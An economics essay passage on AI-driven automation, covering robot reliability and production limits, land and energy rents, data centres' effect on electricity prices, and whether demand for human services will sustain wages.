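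Robots are less reliable at other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google's new model closes a toolbox lid 93% of the time and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. Its predecessor could do neither. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier version succeeded in 74% to 90% of tests with simple grippers. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in only 32% to 44% of tests on four of five tasks.

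General-purpose language models can also control robots, but how well depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that the models mostly fail when they control the joints directly and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that the models' slow reasoning causes long delays between commands.

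Better software may make up for limited hardware. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots managed both using only cameras, after training on video demonstrations. Binder argues that machines have long been capable of skilled work when competently controlled, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

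Reliability could still delay automation for longer than average success rates suggest. In the interview with Patel, Trammell cites a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a firm may decline to automate nine tenths of a job if the machine does that part worse than a person would. One bad weld, for example, can ruin an otherwise good car. Trammell notes that the argument reverses once machines become better than people, because the tenth still done by a person then lowers the quality of the rest.

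### Factories, electricians and other bottlenecks

Even with perfect software, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but the trend may not last because most of these robots are for research and marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature business, doubles about every eight years.

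The tightest component limit identified is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Existing output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

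Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, without much help from robots. Making ten million a year would take roughly 20 very large factories and up to 120,000 people to operate them, so finding workers should not be a serious obstacle.

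How much relief that brings depends on whether production keeps growing. Suppose each robot does the work of five people, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. Robots built at a steady 10 million a year would take 20 years to match the work of a billion people. If production started at that level and doubled every year, they would take between four and five years.

The data-centre build-out is already a small example of a physical bottleneck, because data centres need a lot of wiring and new electricians take years to train. 赵, in *芯片、电费、工资全面涨价*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that average hourly pay at American electrical and wiring contractors was 6.5% higher in April 2026 than a year before, compared with 3.6% across the private sector. Wholesale prices of electronic components rose by 27% in the year to May. The pay figure covers all such contractors, including those who rewire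 houses, so it probably understates the increase on data-centre sites and can't prove that data centres caused it. It is consistent with the expectation that cheap digital work makes the physical work supporting it more expensive for a while.

Minerals seem less likely to stop the expansion. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so a tenfold rise in its costs would raise total costs by about 9%. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar panels to multiply the world's energy use by a hundred would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times that much, though mostly in concentrations too low to be worth mining now. However, a sudden shortage of an input can hold up production even if that input is a small share of total costs. A lack of reducers would do so, although they are cheap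 compared with the work a robot could do.

Permits are a bigger worry, at least for timing. Binder argues that if one state or country blocks automated factories, the industry will move to another that allows them and grow rich there. This is fairly convincing for washing machines and robots, which a permissive country can export, but much less so for power lines, mines and houses, which need permission where they are built.

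## Land and energy as inputs in limited supply

Robots that build robots can increase the number of factories, but not the amount of land in the centre of Paris. In the appliance example, energy, land and minerals made up $29 of the $50 that remained in the price after wages were removed. The owners of such inputs may be able to charge more as everything else gets cheaper. Land and energy prices could behave quite differently, because the supply of land hardly changes, while the supply of energy can grow enormously but not quickly.

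### Ricardo's theory of rent

Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) gives the classic account of what land earns. Ricardo used the word rent only for what a tenant pays for the land's natural qualities. Payment for barns, drains or fences is a return on investment.

Suppose the same labour and equipment produce 100 quarters (an old measure of volume) of corn a year on the best land, 90 on middling land and 80 on poor land. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent for it. Once a growing population needs the middling land too, a farmer does equally well by farming it rent-free or by paying 10 quarters a year for the best land, so the best land earns a rent of 10. When farmers start to use the poor land as well, the rent on the best land rises to 20 and the middling land earns 10.

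The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on the poorest land in use, which earns no rent. High rents are therefore a result of high corn prices, or as Ricardo put it, "a rent is paid because corn is high". If landlords gave up their rents, bread would cost the same and farmers would be richer.

Progress can lower rents. In another of Ricardo's examples, a farmer invests four equal sums in the same land, and they yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain. The rent is the amount by which each of the first three yields exceeds the last, or 60 quarters in total. Then a better manure adds 25 quarters to each yield. The first three investments now produce 345 quarters, slightly more than the 340 quarters people ate before, so the farmer drops the fourth and the rent falls to 30.

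Ricardo expected cheaper food to increase the population, which would eventually push rents back up. That seems unlikely in rich countries today, where population no longer follows the food supply and grocery bills grow much more slowly than incomes. AI that improved crop yields could therefore lower farmland rents for a long time, unless landowners found another use for the land.

### How automation could shift income to land

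Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper on income distribution and unemployment. Firms can manufacture machines that do human work, so they keep making them until the last one earns only what it costs. People who do the same work then earn no more than the machines. The gains go to the owners of inputs that production still needs but nobody can make more of, such as land.

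Suppose work earns 80% of income and land 20%, and these shares stay fixed. If machines increase the amount of work tenfold, output and total land rent both rise 6.3-fold (10^0.8), while pay per unit of work falls by 37%.

Constant income shares imply an elasticity of substitution of one between work and land. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited work would raise output only fivefold, and nearly all of that output would go to landowners, whose rents would rise 25-fold. If it were above one, land's share of income would shrink as machines multiplied. How much landowners gain therefore depends on how easily producers can substitute machines for land. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* extends the argument to energy, which AI also needs, and considers taxing both land and energy.

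### What the price of a home pays for

The price of a home covers raw land, its location, the building, and permission to build. Raw land is worth roughly as much as farmland far from any city. A location is valuable because of what is nearby, such as jobs or a beach. Permission is valuable when authorities allow fewer homes than builders could profitably supply.

In an invented example, a small plot has room for one flat per floor. Taller buildings need stronger foundations and lifts, so the first floor costs $200,000 to build, the second $240,000 and the third $300,000. If flats sell for $300,000 and anyone may build, a developer will pay up to $160,000 for the plot, because the first floor earns $100,000 above its cost and the second $60,000. That $160,000 is rent in Ricardo's sense, with floors in place of fields. Almost all of it pays for the location, since a plot that size would cost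 very little as farmland.

Now suppose the city limits every building to two floors, and the shortage raises the price of a flat to $360,000. The plot is then worth $280,000, and permission to add a third floor would be worth $60,000.

If robots then halve construction costs and the height limit stays in place, the number of flats and their price do not change. The plot's value rises to $500,000, so its owner receives the whole saving. Without the limit, developers would add floors until flats became cheaper. Automated construction might therefore do little for tenants in cities that restrict building.

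### Land prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles house prices for 14 advanced economies since 1870 from more than 60 sources. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. Between 1950 and 2012, the average house price rose 3.3-fold. Residential land prices rose 7.5-fold over the same period, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold.

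Few countries have long records of residential land prices, so Knoll and colleagues worked backwards from house prices and construction costs. They assumed that land makes up half the value of housing:

house price ratio = (land price ratio)^0.5 × (construction cost ratio)^0.5

If land makes up half the value, it accounts for 84% of the logarithmic increase (0.5 × ln 7.5 / ln 3.3). The figure is 76% if land makes up a quarter of the value and 92% if it makes up three quarters. The calculated prices closely matched separate records in the four countries where a comparison was possible.

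A land price calculated in this way includes the value of permission to build, so the method can't separate out the effect of planning rules. Farmland prices have more than doubled since 1900 in the 11 countries with data, growing only about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than house prices. Restrictions on city building are therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise in land prices, though farm subsidies may also have raised farmland prices.

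Before 1914, population and incomes grew substantially, but residential land did not become more expensive. Railways and trams probably helped keep prices down by bringing more land within reach of city jobs. This matters for forecasts about AI because growth can evidently continue for decades without raising land prices if enough new land becomes useful. Residential land then lost value between the wars, and on average took until the 1970s to recover.

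Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that housing plays a similar role in the division of income. In the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010, housing income after depreciation rose from about 3% to 9% of the total, while the share from other private capital fell from 23% to 20%. Not all of the housing income went to landlords, because official statistics also credit rent to people who live in their own homes.

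Thomas Piketty attributed the recent rise in the capital share to accumulation, with savers owning more capital relative to income. Rognlie objects that accumulation raises the net capital share only if firms can replace labour with capital more easily than most estimates suggest. Scarcity is a better explanation for housing. If people find it hard to do without space, a shortage raises rents by a larger percentage than it reduces the quantity of housing, so owners receive a larger share of total income.

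### Must AI raise land rents?

Land rents seem likely to rise, given Korinek and Stiglitz's argument and the record since 1950. In Song's model, however, rents rise only if total spending on automated goods falls, which depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more of them.

In the simplest version, everyone has 10 units of resources and one plot of land. A person can use resources directly or turn each unit into A automated goods, so an automated good costs 1/A. Let x be the number of automated goods a person buys, z the resources left over and p the price of using a plot. One more automated good is worth 2x^(−ρ), where a higher ρ means that people lose interest in extra goods faster. One more unit of leftover resources is worth 1/z. The land price follows in three steps:

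1. The last unit of resources must be worth the same in both uses, so 2A·x^(−ρ) = 1/z, which gives z = x^ρ/(2A).
2. Resources must add up, so x/A + z = 10. Substituting for z gives x + x^ρ/2 = 10A.
3. People value land and leftover resources equally, so they spend the same amount on each, and p = z = 10 − x/A.

If A rises from 1 to 100, the results are:

| ρ | Automated goods per person | Resources spent on them | Land price |
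| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.6 → 43.7 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 6.4 → 9.6 |
| 1 | 6.7 → 667 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 → 984 | 8.5 → 9.8 | 1.5 → 0.16 |

When ρ is 2, people soon have enough automated goods and use the resources they save to bid for land. When ρ is 0.5, they buy 115 times as many automated goods, spend more on them in total, and have so little left that the price of land falls by 89%. Song's own simulations, with ρ set to 0.6, 1 and 1.8, show the same pattern.

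Other things equal, the elasticity of demand for automated goods is 1/ρ. The long decline in computing's share of income suggests that this elasticity is below one, and therefore that land rents will rise. The recent surge in spending on AI chips, for as long as it lasts, suggests an elasticity above one.

The condition on spending also assumes that total resources stay fixed. Suppose robots raise resources from 10 to 30 units per person, while spending on automated goods rises from 4 to 9. The amount left over grows from 6 to 21 units, and rents rise with it, even though people spend more on automated goods. For an economy close to full automation, this growth in total resources probably matters more than the curvature of demand.

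Song also acknowledges that the model has a single fixed good and leaves out migration, credit and new construction, and that the numerical results test the theorems without using data on actual rents. Song discloses using generative AI extensively for derivations, code and drafting, and says that all the proofs still had to be verified by hand before submission. The three steps above, however, are easy to check.

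An input in fixed supply can stop earning rent. In one of Song's simulations, better technology gets more out of a fixed stock of compute while demand stays the same, and the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost zero. In another, compute puts a hard cap on output and people still want more, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. Farmland resembles the first case when yields grow faster than demand for food, and a power line running at full capacity to a data centre resembles the second.

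### Rents, interest rates and the price of a plot

Rent is what land earns each year. What a buyer pays for the land itself depends on future rents and on the interest rate r. If rents grow at a steady rate g, then:

price of land = yearly rent / (r − g)

Higher incomes raise rents, because richer people compete for a limited number of homes near a park or the sea. But fast growth also tends to raise interest rates, because investors can earn high returns on robots and factories, and people who expect to be richer want to borrow.

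The standard formula for this effect in growth theory is r = d + θ·g, where r is the interest rate, g is the economy's growth rate, d measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose d is 2%, θ is 2, and rents grow as fast as the economy. At 2% growth, the interest rate is 6% and land sells for 25 years' rent. At 10% growth, the interest rate is 22% and land sells for about 8 years' rent, so rents would have to triple to keep the price where it was. If θ is 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster rent growth, and land sells for 50 years' rent in both cases.

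An AI boom could make renting a flat much more expensive while the price of buying one stagnated. Buyers who needed a mortgage would gain little from the stagnant price, because interest rates would be so high.

### Energy supply can grow, but slowly

Many wholesale electricity markets pay every power station a price that covers the cost of the most expensive one in use. Suppose three power stations have costs of $20, $40 and $90 per megawatt-hour. If demand from new data centres requires the third to run, the price rises from $40 to $90, and the owner of the cheapest earns $70 above cost instead of $20. The extra profit is a Ricardian rent, but it lasts only until somebody builds enough cheap power stations.

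Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. World consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

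The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3%. The electricity needed for a given AI task is falling rapidly, but more people are using AI, and they increasingly use it for energy-intensive work such as running agents.

Global electricity supply should be able to keep up with demand from data centres. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* forecasts that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year through 2030, more than ten times the average yearly increase the IEA expects in data centres' electricity use.

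The difficulty is getting power to particular places at particular times. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines and transformers among the current constraints. It is an opinion piece written mostly by investors, but the IEA also sees near-term bottlenecks. These shortages should end once manufacturers catch up with demand.

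### Have data centres raised electricity bills?

The Associated Press reported in July that investment in data centres had made electricity more expensive. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a later working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices by $5.40 per MWh for industrial customers and $1.70 for households in the areas they studied. That adds $17 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), described the effect on residential prices found in the same research as small.

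A working paper from MIT gives a higher estimate of 2.1%. The average household price was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, a 2.1% increase costs the same household about $38 a year. This is roughly twice the other estimate, but both are small compared with a yearly bill of about $1,800.

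Industrial customers probably face larger increases because their prices tend to be closer to wholesale. More of a household's bill goes to local wires, and regulators often have to approve changes. The average also hides differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

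Some evidence even suggests that growing demand has held prices down. R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Friday*, a think-tank commentary, reports that rates have mostly risen more slowly in the states where electricity use has grown fastest. This makes sense if the grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share the cost of the same lines and power stations. But companies prefer to build data centres where power is cheap and easy to expand, so the comparison may partly reflect their choice of location. The R Street Institute expects the benefit to run out at some point.

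The IEA reports that the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. If a household's electricity bill rose in 2026, the main cause may therefore be the price of gas, even if there is a new data centre nearby.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on spare capacity. A new data centre can lower everyone's rates when the grid has enough spare capacity to supply it, and raise them when the utility has to build new lines or run its most expensive power stations. The small effects measured so far are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI's demand for electricity grew tenfold within a few years.

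### How far energy use can grow

Over a few decades, people can build a great many power stations, and the limits become physical. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use roughly 20 terawatts of energy in all forms. The ratio is close to 9,000. At 3% growth a year, energy use would take about three centuries to catch up with sunlight, but at 30% it would take only 35 years. Other limits would come sooner:

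| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar farms on an area equal to all farmland | about 20 | 100 | 11 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | about 60 | 140 | 16 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | about 9,000 | 310 | 35 |
| Everything the Sun emits | about 20 trillion | 1,030 | 117 |

These are rough calculations. The farmland row assumes that a hectare of solar farm produces 80 kilowatts on average.

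Nearly all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, so fusion or nuclear power on the scale in the table would eventually warm the planet by roughly one or two degrees, even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

The limits apply to energy use rather than output, so an economy can keep growing after its energy use levels off if it gets more value from each kilowatt-hour, as AI companies have been doing. Heating a room or melting steel leaves less scope for such savings. If energy use ever approached these limits, the best sites for producing energy would start to earn lasting rents, much as city land does today.

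### When machines and people need the same land and power

In a shortage, electricity tends to go to whoever will pay most for it. An H100 chip with its share of server and cooling equipment draws perhaps 1.3 kilowatts. Even at the household price, running it costs 24 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the $2.74 an hour its owner could rent it out for in October. If electricity prices tripled, the owner would still make money by leaving the chip on, while many families would turn down the heating.

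Owners of machines could outbid farmers for land. Suppose a hectare of solar panels produces $28,000 worth of electricity a year and the equipment costs $25,000 a year. The operator can pay up to $3,000 a year for the land. If robots cut the equipment cost to $10,000 and demand from data centres keeps the electricity price up, the operator can pay up to $18,000. A wheat farmer could match that only if wheat became much more expensive.

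At today's energy use, solar panels would hardly affect food, because enough panels to supply the whole world would cover an area equal to about 5% of farmland. By Ricardo's logic, developers would also start with deserts and other land that has few uses. Competition with food for land would become serious only if energy use grew many times over and most of the growth came from solar panels on land. People who live on wages alone would then be in the weakest position, since automation could lower their pay while food and power became more expensive.

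Several developments could ease the competition:

- Denser building gets more homes out of the same plot, and automated construction would make height cheaper. As in the example of the flats, this helps tenants only where the authorities allow it.
- Better farming could free a lot of land. Most farmland supports livestock, so a cheap substitute for meat would release more of it than better wheat would. Stacked indoor farms save land too, but their lamps need so much electricity that each hectare of crops could require several hectares of solar panels.
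- New energy sources can reduce the need for land. Solar power was the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply in 2025 for the first time, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Nuclear and fusion plants would need far less space per unit of energy, but they would run into the limit on waste heat.
- Space offers far more sunlight. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and data centres in orbit would need no farmland and would release their heat away from the planet. Whether they make sense depends mainly on the cost of launching and maintaining them. At 30% growth a year, even the Sun's whole output would postpone the limit by only about 80 years.

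The supply of desirable locations is harder to expand. Self-driving cars could make long journeys less tiring, and people who no longer commuted could move to cheaper places, which would lower rents in business districts. But many people would still want to live near friends and family or beside the sea, and higher incomes would let them bid more for the homes there.

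## Services people want from other people

Human time, like seaside land, is scarce because nobody can manufacture more of it. But it keeps its price under automation only if buyers won't accept a machine's work instead. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, thinks buyers will insist on people often enough that human work will remain a large part of the economy.

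### Imas's argument

Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), reasons in five steps:

1. AI makes commodities cheap. A commodity here is anything whose buyer doesn't care who made it.
2. Lower prices raise real incomes, since the same money buys more.
3. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on things with a high income elasticity.
4. Many of those things are relational services, in which the human is part of what the customer buys.
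5. Spending and jobs therefore move to relational services. If these also stay harder to automate, the Baumol effect increases their share of spending further.

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on commodities and $10,000 on relational services. If AI halves commodity prices, the household can buy the same commodities for $20,000. If it spends half of the savings on more relational services, such as tutoring and restaurant meals, their share of its budget rises from 20% to 40%. This example assumes that automation does not reduce the household's income.

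Comin and colleagues provide good support for the third step, finding that rising incomes explain most of the past movement of workers between sectors. The fourth step is newer and less certain. Imas defends it with the literary scholar René Girard's idea that people want things partly because others want them. Unlike the appetite for bread, the desire to have what others lack has no obvious limit.

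Imas's opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then decided this was a mistake. It now employs more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credits details such as handwritten notes on cups, but he also credits better seats, which don't depend on baristas.

### Wanting a human and needing one

Hospitals employ nurses for at least two reasons. No robot can yet do everything a nurse does, and many patients would want a person at the bedside even if a robot could do the job. Better robots would remove only the first reason. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues that a worker's pay cannot stay above the cost of the compute that would replace them, but this applies only where the customer accepts the replacement.

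To separate the two reasons, researchers would have to offer people the same service from a human and from an equally good machine, and measure how much more they would pay for the human. Imas told Patel that economists don't have this data. He proposed surveys that vary which parts of a service a machine performs. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and tells patients what is wrong with them. If patients would pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis after machines had done everything else, Imas would count the job as relational.

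*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that some tasks will always need people because AI's training data contain no first-hand experience, such as a teacher's sense that a pupil has stopped listening. Nurses and teachers would then keep their work even if patients and pupils didn't care whether a person helped them. One of Wong's examples is IKEA, whose chatbot was resolving about 47% of customer enquiries within two years. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers.

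Wong's claim of permanence seems too strong. A machine might learn to recognize when a pupil is confused from video and later test results without having been bored in class, much as robots learned to insert keys without a sense of touch. If IKEA's customers still chose human designers once AI gave equally good advice, that would support Imas's explanation rather than Wong's.

Price histories can't show which explanation is right either. Wong reports that since 1950, prices for health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than prices for consumer goods. Both explanations predict this, because until recently customers couldn't choose a machine instead of a person.

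### What the experiments measured

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI had contributed to the picture and whether one copy existed or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to that of AI-made work. Imas attributes the difference to AI work feeling reproducible however few copies exist.

In both Imas's essay and his interview with Patel, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The essay gives no sample size, and in the interview Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print.

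The premium for human work may also depend on how sellers present it. Columbia Business School describes experiments by a researcher named Horton in which participants valued human-made art more highly when the comparison mentioned AI, but not when the same piece was unlabelled and nobody mentioned AI. In an economy full of AI products, buyers would see constant reminders of AI, which should help human artists who can prove they did the work.

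Exclusivity raises prices even when AI is not involved. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, ran four experiments in which some people lost the chance to buy:

| Product and setting | Who lost the chance to buy | Effect on the others' offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirt, ordinary sale | a random part of the group | nearly 50% higher |
| T-shirt, auction (274 people) | up to three people in groups of four to eight | average bid up from about $1.12 to $1.90 |
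| Art print, online (446 people) | possibly three others instead of one | 68 cents higher, from $3.67, if the others were at least as keen |
| Art print, online (100 people) | 40 people chosen at random | median up from $4 to $6 |

Imas writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled, but the published increases are mostly closer to 50%. The design rules out several other explanations. The auction always had exactly one shirt, so excluding people did not make the shirt scarcer. Barring only the people who wanted it least had little effect on the seller's expected revenue. Among participants in the third experiment who knew that the others were at least as keen as they were, 51% offered more as the risk of exclusion grew, and 20% offered less.

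These results are good evidence that many people enjoy having what others want and can't get. They are much weaker evidence that people want human work, because the custom T-shirt was as exclusive as the art print. Rich people could satisfy the same desire by buying beachfront land or old paintings, which would create hardly any jobs.

The experiments apply even less well to care and teaching. Some parents pay for a school because it turns other children away, but a service that reaches everybody cannot get its value from exclusion. The argument that people will want humans to provide mass services therefore has to rest on a wish for empathy and human contact. Imas believes this wish is strong, and it may well be, but none of these experiments measured how much more a patient would pay for a human nurse than for an equally competent robot.

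### What richer households buy

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2018) found that richer American households buy more labour-intensive goods and services. He calculated what share of the price of each of 373 goods and services ends up as pay, counting the whole supply chain, and matched these shares to the spending of 91,894 households between 1980 and 2015. The labour share of what a household bought was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. Hubmer reports the same pattern in the published version (2023).

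Growth should therefore raise the labour share as more people spend like the rich. But the labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer attributes this to equipment prices, which fell by 6.3% a year over that period and led firms to replace workers with machines. Until the early 1980s, the effects of rising incomes and cheaper equipment had roughly cancelled out.

Hubmer's estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 1.3 to 1.4, well above the 0.3 to 0.7 in the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite. One likely reason is that his figure includes substitution all along the supply chain, such as buying parts from a more automated supplier. If the higher figure is right, cheap machines are a bigger threat to the labour share than most of the growth models assume.

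Labour-intensive spending is also a poor measure of relational spending. A hotel bill pays for cleaners, though many guests don't want contact with them, and tuition pays for a college's accountants as well as its lecturers. Imas cites 2022 survey figures in which the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, with larger gaps in dining out, entertainment and education. Those categories include both human and automated goods. Household surveys also leave out most government-funded schooling and care, so they are weak evidence of how much of these services a richer society would want.

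### New kinds of automated goods

Philip Trammell accepts that the rich spend more on human services at any given time, but in the Forethought essay he doubts that this predicts what everyone will buy later. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts as these became plentiful, so singers would eventually receive nearly all income. After a thousand years of growth, singers receive almost none of it, because people invented cars, smartphones and many other things to buy.

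Trammell also reports that the original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Its rivals kept inventing new drinks rather than flooding the market with a single one, and he expects intelligent machines to keep inventing new products across the whole economy.

Imas objects that performers are the wrong comparison. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American output, but education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people. This fairly corrects the Mongolian story. But those sectors are large mainly because machines have not been able to do the work, so their size doesn't show how many customers would insist on a human.

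Some evidence suggests that the rich are not especially drawn to new inventions. Carvalho (2026) finds in American transaction data that firms selling to the highest earners are less innovation-intensive. This counts somewhat against Trammell, although these firms may be selling exclusivity or good locations instead of human service.

#### A calculation with variety and satiation

An example shows how much human service's share of spending depends on new varieties of automated goods. Suppose a person buys one unit each of ten kinds of automated good and one unit of human service, all at the same price. Human service receives 1/11 of spending, or about 9%. Now suppose machines produce ten times as many automated goods in total, while the hours of human service stay fixed.

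Let N be the number of kinds of automated good, so that the person gets q = 100/N units of each. One more unit of a kind is worth q^(−ρ), where a higher ρ again means that people tire of extra goods faster. One more unit of human service is still worth 1. Prices match these values, so spending on automated goods is N·q·q^(−ρ), and:

share of spending on human service = 1 / (1 + N·q^(1−ρ))

| Kinds of automated good | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
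| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (nothing new) | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 100 (variety grows as fast as output) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If people tire quickly of each good and nobody invents anything new, Imas's sector makes up more than half of the economy. With a formula like Trammell's, in which the value of extra units falls exponentially, it would reach 99%. But if variety grows as fast as output, the share falls to 1% no matter how quickly people tire of each good.

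New human services would raise the human share. When ρ is 1 and people divide the same hours among several new services, the human share is the number of human services divided by the number of all goods and services. It would stay at 9% if the number of human services and the number of machine-made products both grew tenfold. Trammell's conclusion therefore requires the number of machine-made products to grow at a faster rate than the number of human services. That seems likely under full automation, though nobody has measured either rate.

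#### High prices with a low labour share

Human service can become much more expensive even as labour's share of income falls sharply. If the quantity of automated goods rises tenfold, ρ is 0.5, and there are no new kinds of goods, an hour of human service trades for 3.2 times as many automated goods as before. Yet human service's share of spending falls from 9% to 3%, because the quantity of automated goods has grown by more than the relative price of service. If machines make everything else, labour's share of income is at most 3%.

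The share going to most workers could be lower still, because part of the price of a restaurant meal goes to whoever owns the building and the brand, and a few stars may collect much of the pay. In American arts, entertainment and recreation, wages are about half of the sector's output and less than 0.6% of national output.

Imas and Trammell disagree less about the labour share than their essays suggest. Imas allows that it may fall a long way and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects it to approach zero eventually, but he thinks wages may still rise. He adds that some spending on automated production, such as military spending, may never reach a limit because each side wants more than its rival. People who keep reinvesting instead of hiring musicians would also gain a growing share of wealth.

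### Could people come to prefer machines?

Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell writes that he would pay not to watch most films, including many he would somewhat enjoy, because they take time away from other things. He also argues that rich people who prefer driverless taxis would not take human-driven ones even if those were free. A slight preference for human company may therefore not change what people choose once the automated alternative is much better. If an AI tutor taught in two hours what a class learns in five, a child with the human teacher would spend three more hours learning the same material. Many parents would still choose the teacher for some lessons, but probably not for all.

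Tastes may change as well. Imas acknowledges the argument that people will come to see AI therapists as better than human ones. He answers that people who want human contact are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution should preserve the preference. But habits can change within a single generation, much faster than evolution works.

In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas draws a comparison with photography. Many portrait painters lost their living after the first practical cameras appeared in 1839, but painting flourished because artists turned to what a camera could not do. The example shows that human work can survive a good mechanical substitute, but not what share of income it will earn. People in the portrait painters' position could still lose their living.

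### Who would do the work, and who would pay

Even a lasting preference for human service might not keep pay high. Workers who lose other jobs would look for work in care, teaching and hospitality. If the elasticity of demand for these services is 0.5, doubling the number of workers cuts their hourly pay by 75%, unless higher incomes raise demand at the same time. Imas himself cites American telephone operators. Companies automated their work between 1920 and 1940, and the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

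Rising incomes have helped low-paid service workers before. According to *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, the sectors that grow as people get richer employ many high-skilled and many low-skilled workers. In the paper's model, rising incomes account for 210% of the increase in low-skilled workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016. The figure exceeds 100% because other forces pushed those wages down over the same period.

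That may not happen again if automation gives most of the income to a small group. If the richest 1% of households had to employ half of the rest, each would have to hire the members of about 50 other households, far more than it could use as tutors, cooks and carers. Mass employment in human services therefore requires many customers with money, or governments that tax the owners of machines and hire teachers and nurses.

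Imas warns that his argument fits rich countries best. Many poorer countries depend on making commodities for rich ones. If robots let rich countries make those goods at home, a garment town in Bangladesh could lose the wages that now pay for its teashops and private tutors. People there might value human company as much as people in rich countries do, but be unable to pay each other much for it. Some could sell lessons or advice abroad by video, but AI is the closest substitute for that kind of service. Tourism looks safer because rich customers travel to receive the service in person.

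## What a wage can buy after automation

Most people pay for goods and services out of their wages, and whether automation lets those wages buy more depends on what they are spent on. Suppose hourly pay falls from $20 to $10, the price of having a contract checked falls from $1 to 1 cent, and a room still costs $800 a month. An hour's pay now buys 1,000 contract checks instead of 20, but a month's rent takes 80 hours of work to earn instead of 40.

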